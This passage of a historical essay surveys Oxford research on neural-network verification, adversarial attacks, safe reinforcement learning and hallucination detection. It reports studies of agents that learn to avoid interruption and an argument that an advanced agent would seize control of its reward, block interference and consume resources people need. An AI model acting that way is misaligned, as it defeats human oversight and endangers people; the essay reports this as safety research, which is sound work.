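| *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −6 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −6 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | −4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 |

The two remaining quarters mirror these, so *y* is at least −4 everywhere and the proof is complete.

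Interval arithmetic gave a poor first bound because it ignored that *a* and *b* can't both be positive. A tighter method draws a straight line above each ReLU. The lines give *a* ≤ (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + 4)/2 and *b* ≤ (−*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + 4)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives *a* + *b* ≤ 4, which proves the property without any splitting. Such bounds take longer to compute, so a designer has to choose between bounding many pieces quickly and bounding fewer pieces more slowly.

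Bunel and colleagues showed that two existing verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, were forms of branch and bound that split on whether a ReLU is on or off. Their best version instead split the range of inputs into pieces. It used quick, rough bounds to decide which input to split, and recomputed the linear bounds for every piece. This took 1.81 seconds per piece on average, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer pieces.

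The main test used 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Reluplex proved or disproved 79.26% of the properties within two hours each. The new method settled 98.40% within one hour each, and matched Reluplex's rate in about a hundredth of the time. On a new set of networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, no method settled more than half of the properties, though the largest layers had only 100 units. Problems became harder with more inputs, wider layers and properties that were only narrowly true or false.

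A sequel, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* by Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), introduced a way of choosing splits that worked for convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with many inputs. The paper still described verification methods in general as "far from scaling to realistic neural networks".

### Attacks on vision networks

Torr also worked on networks well beyond that limit. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) cited the work of Bunel and colleagues as progress, but noted that such methods did not scale to the networks they studied, and tested those networks with attacks instead. A successful attack shows that a network is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

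Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, car or pedestrian. Researchers had mostly studied adversarial examples on networks that give one label to a whole image, often a very small one. Arnab and colleagues tested eight designs of segmentation network on 346 internet photographs and 500 street scenes taken from cars. The simplest of their attacks was the fast gradient sign method:

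$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attack changes the value of every pixel by the same amount ε, using the gradient of the loss *L* to choose the direction that increases the network's error. ε ranged from 0.25 to 32 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. A stronger attack took many small steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The measure of accuracy was intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area.

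Every network was vulnerable, losing at least 9% of its IoU even with ε at 0.25, which usually leaves the pixels unchanged once they are rounded to whole numbers. PSPNet was the most accurate network on ordinary photographs, but the most robust was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three sizes. Size in memory was also a poor predictor of robustness. E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, withstood attacks about as well as a network with 512.6 megabytes. Networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, generally did better than those without them.

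DeepLab's advantage came partly because an attack designed for one image size transfers badly to another. The full-size network kept 37.7% of its IoU under a one-step attack designed for full-size images, but 93.6% under one designed for half-size images. This suggested a simple defence, which was to alter each image slightly, for example by compressing it, before the network processes it. Arnab and colleagues tried several such alterations, first against an attacker who didn't know about them and then against one who did. With no defence, DeepLab's IoU under the stronger attack was 15.5%.

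| Alteration before processing | IoU when the attacker ignores it | IoU when the attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blurring | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Random colour changes | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Random conversion to grey | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Most of the protection disappeared in the second case. Arnab and colleagues invoked Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

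They found a similar illusion in conditional random fields, a component that encourages neighbouring pixels to take the same label. Networks with this component resisted simple attacks better because they were overconfident. Their average confidence was 99.1%, against 95.2% without the component, and such confident predictions give an attacker a very weak gradient to follow. An attacker could get round this by aiming for the least likely label, or by computing the attack on the same network without the component. So a high confidence score, which Gal had warned against reading as certainty, could also make a network look more robust than it was.

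### Guarantees for Bayesian networks

The methods of Huang, Bunel and their colleagues apply to a network with one fixed setting of its parameters. In a Bayesian network, some of the possible settings may be safe while others are not. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a paper from Kwiatkowska's group, combined the two subjects by asking how much of the distribution is safe. For a set of inputs *T* and a set of acceptable outputs *S*, the quantity of interest is

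$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\Pr_{\omega\sim p(\omega\mid D)}\big[f^{\omega}(x)\in S\ \text{ for every } x\in T\big]$$

This is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior behaves acceptably on every input in the set, whereas Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty for one input at a time.

Wicker and colleagues computed a lower bound by applying interval arithmetic to the parameters as well as the inputs. For example, a network might have a single weight, *y* = *ωx*, where the posterior for *ω* is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and any output between 0.5 and 1.5 is acceptable. If *ω* lies between 0.6 and 1.3, the output must lie between 0.54 and 1.43, so all of those weights are safe. That range has a posterior probability of 0.91. Adding the weights from 1.3 to 1.36, which are also safe, raises the lower bound to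 0.94, close to the true probability of 0.95.

A year earlier, in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the group had drawn many networks, checked each one and estimated the proportion that pass. By a standard bound, 738 draws are enough to bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true proportion with 95% confidence. Sampling is simpler than the interval method, but its result can be wrong by bad luck, which the interval method rules out.

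Any error in the approximate posterior affects both routes. If the posterior underestimates the uncertainty, as McAllister and colleagues had warned it could, the guaranteed probability may be too high.

### The vocabulary of the papers

These researchers mostly justified their work by its use in dangerous settings. Bunel and colleagues cited "safety-critical" applications such as self-driving cars. Arnab and colleagues also used the term, for driverless vehicles and medical diagnosis, and mentioned malicious attackers. They measured "robustness". Neither paper used the phrase "AI safety" or discussed machines that might escape human control.

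The version Huang and colleagues published in 2017 called AI safety an important problem and twice cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, alongside a paper on verified artificial intelligence by Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh. They had revised the text since October 2016, so the citations may date from either year. The harm they had in mind was a self-driving car misreading a sign. They cited no work on superintelligence and none by FHI, which was part of the same university. The paper gives no sign that such work influenced them, though it could have done so without being cited.

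Kwiatkowska's group extended an old word to a new kind of system, whereas Gal had renamed an existing problem. Torr's co-authors began studying adversarial examples without adopting the term "AI safety".

### Whether small perturbations matter

Much of this work assumed that an attacker changes an image only slightly. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected to that assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can cover or remove the sign, and gains little by making the change invisible. Gilmer and colleagues held that anyone who studies a set of attack rules "in a security context" must give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. They allowed for hypothetical future threats, but wanted research to lean towards real systems with plausible attackers.

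Some of the evidence Arnab and colleagues discussed supports this criticism. In one experiment they described, other researchers printed altered pictures of traffic signs. A picture designed to fool an object detector from half a metre away did not fool it from a metre and a half, and vice versa. An attacker in the street can't control distance, light and angle as an experimenter can.

Small perturbations are useful to study even if no attacker would ever use them. Two pictures that look identical to a person should get the same label, so a network that labels them differently has made a mistake, whatever caused the difference. A network that fails on these slightly altered pictures also fails any broader requirement that includes them, so they are a sensible place to start when developing verification methods.

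But this reply supports only part of what the papers claimed. A network that passes the test may still fail when there are scratches, fog or a new camera angle, which can change many pixels by a large amount. Huang and colleagues gave scratches and camera angles as motivation, but in their experiments on image classifiers the program selected values inside the network by size and altered those. The objection therefore still applies when small-perturbation results are presented as evidence that a car is secure or safe on the road. It applies less to the aircraft networks, where the properties describe ranges of positions and speeds that a real aircraft could encounter without an attacker.

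Researchers have since tried to verify more realistic changes, with modest results. One set of test problems in a 2026 competition involves a camera moving inside a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### The size of network that can be verified

That competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported thirteen programs. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound, for which its developers cite the paper by Bunel and colleagues. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

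| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

"Settled" means that the program found either a proof or a counterexample. For the image classifiers, it found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The aircraft networks are the same family that Bunel and colleagues used, and three programs settled every problem with a limit of about two minutes. These programs ran on graphics processors, whereas the 2017 tests used a single processor core, so better algorithms explain only part of the gain. The number of parameters is not the only obstacle, as the image generators show. Some of them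 have tens of millions of parameters, but the region to search has just five dimensions.

Image classifiers with several million parameters can therefore be verified, provided that the permitted changes are small. Training a network to be easy to verify helps, though it tends to reduce accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed a classifier trained in this way that labelled 83.54% of small colour pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same for 66.04% of the pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8, 57.19% of the labels were correct and 35.49% could be proved correct and stable.

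Verifiers are software and may have bugs themselves. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-place program and one from the winner. In the long run, they want to require programs to produce proofs that others can check.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify than these classifiers. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team shrank two image transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another set of problems uses sentences, including questions to a medical chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The proof covers the small network but not the language model.

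## 2015 to 2022: people and papers shared with the Future of Humanity Institute

When Kwiatkowska's group applied verification to neural networks in 2016, it cited nothing by FHI, although the institute was by then trying to interest machine learning researchers in its concerns. FHI had hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Many people who built AI systems doubted that the subject had any real science in it. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI's staff regularly attended and published at AI conferences, partly to answer these sceptics and partly out of interest. Sandberg credits this with "helping establish technical AI safety as a credible field". He worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased.

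An early example is "Safely Interruptible Agents", which Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind presented in June 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. A reinforcement learning agent learns from what happens after its actions, including being stopped. If people keep halting a robot in one corridor, it may learn to avoid the corridor or the people. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data distorts its behaviour in other ways. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined an agent that does not learn to avoid or manipulate interruptions, and proved that some standard agents already meet the definition. One is Q-learning, which rates an action by the best move that could follow it, even if the agent actually made a different move. They showed how to modify other agents to meet the definition, including an ideal agent that tends towards optimal behaviour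 in any computable environment. Books such as *Superintelligence* had raised the worry that a machine might resist correction, and the paper proved results about this problem for ordinary algorithms. In the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), Armstrong said that there was still "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community".

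### Scholarships and careers

FHI could also pay for students in other departments. In 2018 it launched scholarships for students starting a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in 2019–2020. *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018), a repost of the call for applications, lists full fees, at least £19,000 a year for living expenses, a desk in FHI's office, and mentoring from its researchers. FHI offered up to eight scholarships to students on about 70 degree programmes, with a "weak preference" for its existing research areas, which included AI safety.

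According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, applicants first had to win a place in an ordinary department, and FHI then chose among those the departments recommended. A computer science student could therefore work under a machine learning professor who did not belong to FHI and sit among philosophers who studied human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, later gave $939,263 for further doctoral places, as Good Ventures, its partner foundation, records.

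At least one scholar, Jan Brauner, joined Gal's group. He was a doctoral student there from 2019 to 2024, with funding from Cancer Research UK and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) scheme, according to OATML's *Jan Brauner*. Ondrej Bajgar moved from a separate FHI training programme to a doctorate at the same Oxford centre for autonomous machines as Brauner. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* shows that a public research council and DeepMind funded him and that FHI made him an affiliate.

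Other people had worked at FHI before they joined OATML. FHI's main contact was Owain Evans, who had a doctorate in philosophy and arrived in 2015. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* describes his FHI research from 2017 as machine learning "focused on AI Safety", and lists talks to Oxford's probabilistic programming group in 2015 and to an Oxford machine learning workshop in 2017. His research assistant was Zachary Kenton, a former string theorist. According to OATML's *Zac Kenton*, Kenton then spent 2018 and 2019 as a postdoctoral researcher under Gal, and his main interest was technical AI safety. While at Oxford, he gave master's students a guest lecture called "Safety in Machine Learning", listed in his *Lecturing experience, University of Oxford*. He later joined DeepMind's safety team.

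Sören Mindermann had also worked at FHI before his doctorate, which ran from 2019 to 2023. OATML's page *Sören Mindermann* lists his supervisors as Gal and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe had set up FHI's programme on the governance of AI. Sebastian Farquhar was the lead author of a 2017 report on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. By 2022 he was publishing with Gal, Mindermann and Brauner. The profile *Sebastian Farquhar* from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes him as a DeepMind scientist working on alignment and an associate member of OATML.

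Osborne's connection to FHI was older and began with work on automation. Frey and Osborne's study of the subject came out of an Oxford programme on future technology that started in 2011 and that Sandberg treats as one of FHI's projects. Sandberg also counts Osborne and Michael Cohen, one of Osborne's doctoral students, among the FHI staff whom Parliament invited to speak.

### Keeping an agent out of the lava

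The best evidence that these contacts affected research is *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019), which had three authors from OATML and one, Evans, from FHI. They studied an agent that trains on a limited number of levels in a simulator, where accidents do no harm, and then gets a single attempt at a level it has never seen, without learning anything further. They expected the agent to fail sometimes, but wanted to know whether it would at least avoid the kinds of danger it had met in training.

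Kenton and colleagues' first levels were five-by-five grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and an attempt ended with no reward after 50 moves. They counted running out of moves as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in a harder one it saw only the squares around it and uncovered the rest by moving.

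The basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. Training pushes each estimate towards

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s*′ is the state it has reached. In a test, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These agents performed perfectly on their training levels and still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 levels.

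As one remedy, Kenton and colleagues trained an **ensemble** of nine networks from different random starting points and averaged their estimates. In one position they illustrated, one network rated moving left as the best move, though it led straight into the lava. The average of all nine favored a different move.

The other remedy was a **catastrophe classifier**, or blocker. During training, the program recorded whether each move ended in lava, and a second network learned to predict this. In a test, the blocker rejected the agent's preferred move if the predicted chance of catastrophe was above a threshold. The agent then had to propose its next choice, and if no move passed, the attempt ended. Evans had worked with William Saunders and others on an earlier version in which a person supervised the training. Here the simulator supplied the labels.

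Both remedies reduced catastrophes significantly on the grids, even with very few training levels. But with more than 100 training levels, agents that used the blocker reached the goal less often than the basic agent, possibly because the blocker also stopped harmless moves.

The second setting was CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels, in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed all the obstacles except lava and switched to PPO, an algorithm that trains a network to choose actions directly. They trained five agents on each of four sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combined the agents either by majority vote or by averaging. Neither method made a significant difference, apart from a slight improvement with 10 levels. Agents that used Monte Carlo dropout, Gal's own method, did worse than a single ordinary agent.

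Kenton and colleagues suspected that the delay between mistake and disaster explained the difference. A fatal move on the grids ends in lava at once, but in CoinRun the character lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot avoid it once in the air. They had already noted that a blocker has the same weakness, because it detects only the last move before the disaster.

They therefore tried using the ensemble as an alarm. Each of the five agents also estimates how much reward will follow from the current position. With μ as the mean of the five estimates and σ as their standard deviation, the system calls for human help when

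$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

passes a threshold. The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. Suppose that all five agents value one position at 2, and that they value another at 5, 4, 2, 0 and −1. The mean is 2 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and about 2.3 in the second, so only σ reveals that the agents disagree about the second position.

On 1,000 new levels, including σ improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead for agents that had trained on 10 levels. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. This limits its practical value, because a person warned one step before the character hits the lava can do nothing if the character is already in mid-air.

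The paper combined interests from both institutions. The blocker came from Evans's earlier research on safe reinforcement learning, and Gal had recommended in his thesis that models for scans and self-driving cars call a person when they are uncertain. Gal had used reinforcement learning before to test uncertainty estimates, but here the aim was to prevent catastrophes. This was a new but modest research problem for the group. The new levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, and the agents could not deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

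### An agent that takes over its own reward

Osborne's work with Cohen was much closer to FHI's original concerns. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Osborne and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter argued that a sufficiently capable agent may seize control of the process that rewards it.

Cohen explained the argument using an imaginary box in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is, so nobody has to define a good world. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and a reinforcement learning agent receives it as its reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

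The agent has to work out whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit all its experience equally well, because the two numbers have never differed. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis the designers intended. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make the camera see a 1 and keep anyone from interfering.

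A simplified calculation shows when such a test is worthwhile. Suppose that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability *q*, that its average reward is now *r*, that it expects *T* more rewards and that the test costs *c*. If the camera hypothesis is right, control of the display raises every later reward to 1, so the test pays when

$$q(1-r)T>c$$

With *q* = 0.01, *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, it is worthwhile once *T* is above 500. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards would not do it.

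Controlling the camera need not be a disaster in itself. Cohen's reason for expecting one is that the agent never has enough security. If it can raise its chance of receiving full reward forever from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, it will use whatever energy that takes, and people need some of that energy to grow food. A small act of tampering would also be a poor strategy, because people would notice it and turn the agent off. The whole argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen discussed exceptions to most of them:

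| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks, for which a fixed way of behaving may be enough |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks useful information | Agents designed to plan differently, one of which Cohen had devised |
| It does not strongly favour the intended hypothesis from the start | A chess program, for which "winning is rewarded" is far simpler than any theory about computers and people |
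| Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake | Agents that care only about the near future |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents with very few possible actions |
| It would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Cohen thought this "pretty clear" |

One of the interviewers raised with Cohen an objection by Alex Turner, who argues that a trained agent does not aim for reward. On this view, training selects behaviour much as breeding selects dogs. A breeder who keeps choosing the dog that performs a task best may produce dogs that are good at the task, but those dogs need not know why their ancestors were chosen. An agent produced this way would have no interest in its reward signal.

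Cohen replied with the case of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another. It has to infer what counts as success from something it observes, such as the score, and it can then interfere with what it observes. He also doubted that a machine could become far better than any person at maximising reward "without trying". His reply is good for agents that have to discover new goals as they work, but weaker for systems whose goals training has already fixed. Cohen accepted that narrow training could produce such systems, so the dispute depends largely on which kind developers build.

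The interviewers also suggested that several advanced agents might restrain one another. Cohen thought this unlikely, since each would have the same reason to take control of its reward, and they could cooperate to secure all their rewards in ways that harm people.

Another response is to remove the incentive through design. Hutter and other researchers had already looked for ways to do this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using causal diagrams to find out when tampering helps an agent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, 2022) applied similar diagrams to parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. For example, a news recommender can earn more clicks by finding articles that suit a reader's interests or by changing those interests. If its designers mark the interests as "delicate", training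 rewards only the effect on clicks that does not come from changing them, so the system gains nothing by manipulating the reader.

Cohen and colleagues considered several other approaches, including agents that imitate people, avoid risk or plan only for the near future, and explained their concerns about each. Cohen was trying to build a "pessimistic" agent whose model of the world used Gaussian processes, the statistical method in which Osborne specialised. He said that something in it was not yet working.

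This was plainly AI safety in the older sense of the term. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Osborne's department also publicised the paper, in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. A member of an engineering department had co-written an argument about existential risk, a subject that the earlier papers on driving, vision and verification had not covered.

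### How far FHI's influence reached

Gal had adopted the term "AI safety" before FHI's contacts with OATML began, but those contacts help explain what some members of his group did afterwards. The paper on lava would probably not have existed in that form without Evans and Kenton, and FHI funded part of Brauner's doctorate.

Gal's earlier use of the term "AI safety" may also have attracted people from FHI. He had written about AI safety in his thesis, which gave students who already worried about advanced AI a reason to choose him. Their arrival would then have reinforced his use of the term.

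A background at FHI also did not determine what someone worked on. ML Anthology's *Mindermann, Sören* lists a 2021 paper with Gal on estimating treatment effects when some causes are hidden, and a 2022 paper with Gal, Brauner and Farquhar on choosing which examples to train a model on. Neither has safety in its title. In 2024, Mindermann published a paper with Evans, Gal and Brauner on detecting lies by language models. Brauner's best-known research was about measures against COVID-19.

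There is no comparable record of Torr's or Kwiatkowska's group sharing staff or papers with FHI. Sandberg does not mention either professor in his account of FHI's growth and its research on AI, but this is weak evidence of separation because he also leaves out Gal, who had several links to the institute. Sandberg also writes that the doctoral scholars included engineers and computer scientists, so a student in either group could have held a scholarship. But Kwiatkowska's group had begun using the term before the scholarships existed.

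FHI was largest just before the pandemic, with about 40 staff. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and describes a long conflict over administration and what counted as good work. The governance team left the university in 2021, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

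The label "AI safety" kept spreading among the machine learning groups during these years, so it did not depend on FHI's growth. People who had already moved could keep sharing the ideas because FHI's dispute was with the philosophers, and Gal's and Osborne's students belonged to other departments. Mindermann and Brauner both finished their doctorates after the freeze, Brauner in the year that FHI closed.

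## 2020 to 2024: language models give the groups a common object

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Before these models spread, the Oxford groups mostly experimented on different systems from one another. Gal's group worked with image classifiers and game-playing agents, Torr's with networks that label street scenes, and Kwiatkowska's with networks small enough to verify. People from FHI worried about agents that nobody had built yet. All of them could study the same language model, because it answers medical questions unreliably, states falsehoods when a user tells it to, and can give harmful help to someone who manipulates it.

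### Many wordings for one meaning

OATML began with its old subject, uncertainty. The entropy formula in Gal's thesis suits a classifier because the possible outputs exclude one another: a picture labelled "beagle" is not also labelled "poodle". Sentences are different. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, pointed out that "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different sequences of tokens with one meaning. A model can divide its probability between them without any real uncertainty about the city. They gave this example:

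| Possible answers | Probabilities | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris; Rome; London | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris; It's Paris; London | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The figures use natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69. The older measure gives both rows the same score, even though the model gives one city a probability of 0.9 in the second row.

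Longer answers also look less certain, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.33 and one of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.01. Kuhn and colleagues sometimes corrected for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, but admitted that the correction had little theoretical justification.

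Kuhn and colleagues kept one fixed model and looked at how its answers varied when they resampled the tokens. They did not use an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, which draws different versions of a network, because the best language models were too large for approximate Bayesian inference and nobody offered them as ensembles. Using a single model made the method easy to apply to existing models, but it gave up the separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty that had been central to Gal's earlier work.

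### Ten answers to one question

The method, semantic entropy, has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model *M* times, changing only the random draw of tokens.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The program compares a new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
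3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c*.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *s* is one answer. The program attaches the question to each answer before checking entailment, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so can't entail anything. In 2023, a small language model called DeBERTa did the checking. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand and found that DeBERTa was right in 92.7% of them on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

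Suppose that ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" all have different wordings. Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The simplest version of the method counts answers, so the groups get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

| Meanings of the ten answers | Entropy of the wordings, by counting | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
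| 10 Canberra | 2.30 | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 10 Sydney | 2.30 | 0 |

The standard version weights each answer by its probability. If the length-corrected probabilities total 3.6 for Canberra, 0.9 for Sydney and 0.3 for Melbourne, dividing each by their sum of 4.8 gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.70. The division is necessary because the length correction can push a group's total above one. The counting version uses only the text of the answers, so it also works on a commercial model whose owner does not reveal probabilities.

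The last row of the table is the method's main weakness. Ten identical mistakes get the same score as ten correct answers.

### Trivia, mathematics and biographies

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of freely available language models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge from memory, and CoQA, which tests understanding of a passage given to the model. The 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions. On TriviaQA, its ten answers to a question fell into an average of 3.89 groups when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

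The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC. For semantic entropy, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups of answers also did fairly well, scoring 0.79 and 0.66.

These results were best when the randomness of the sampling was set to an intermediate level. If it was too low, the ten answers hardly differed, and if it was too high, they became less accurate.

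A larger study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), followed in *Nature*. People use "hallucination" for almost any false output of a language model, but Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model sometimes named the correct mutation as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named a different one.

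"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (2024) tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Each test used 400 questions. The researchers withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

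| Method | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Measures disagreement in meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether one of them is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Measures disagreement in wording | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Learns from marked examples to predict errors from the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which is the old problem of distribution shift. P(True) improved with model size, so it may be less of a disadvantage to use it with more capable models. The comparison also counted consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so it probably understates how well the method finds confabulations.

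Paragraphs needed extra steps, because a model that writes the same biography twice may describe the person's family one time and career the next. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the results into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then gave three new answers to each question. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This method outperformed both a version of P(True) and simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Once the most suspect 20% of claims were removed, however, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

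Part of the progress since 2023 came from fixing problems in the earlier work. In a blog post about *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), the OATML researchers reported that a different formula for estimating the entropy worked much better. They had also fixed bugs that made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

### The cost of asking ten times

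OATML estimated that computing semantic entropy took roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons between them. Kossen, Han and colleagues, all from OATML, reduced the extra computation to almost nothing in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, divided the results into high and low, and recorded the model's internal state for each question. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict "high" or "low" from the internal state. After training, the method needed only a single pass through the model, and the prediction worked even before the model had produced the first word of an answer.

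The probe performed worse than full sampling, but it transferred to new tasks better than probes trained to predict directly whether an answer was correct, and nobody had to mark its training answers as right or wrong. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) kept the sampling and used a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, which needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

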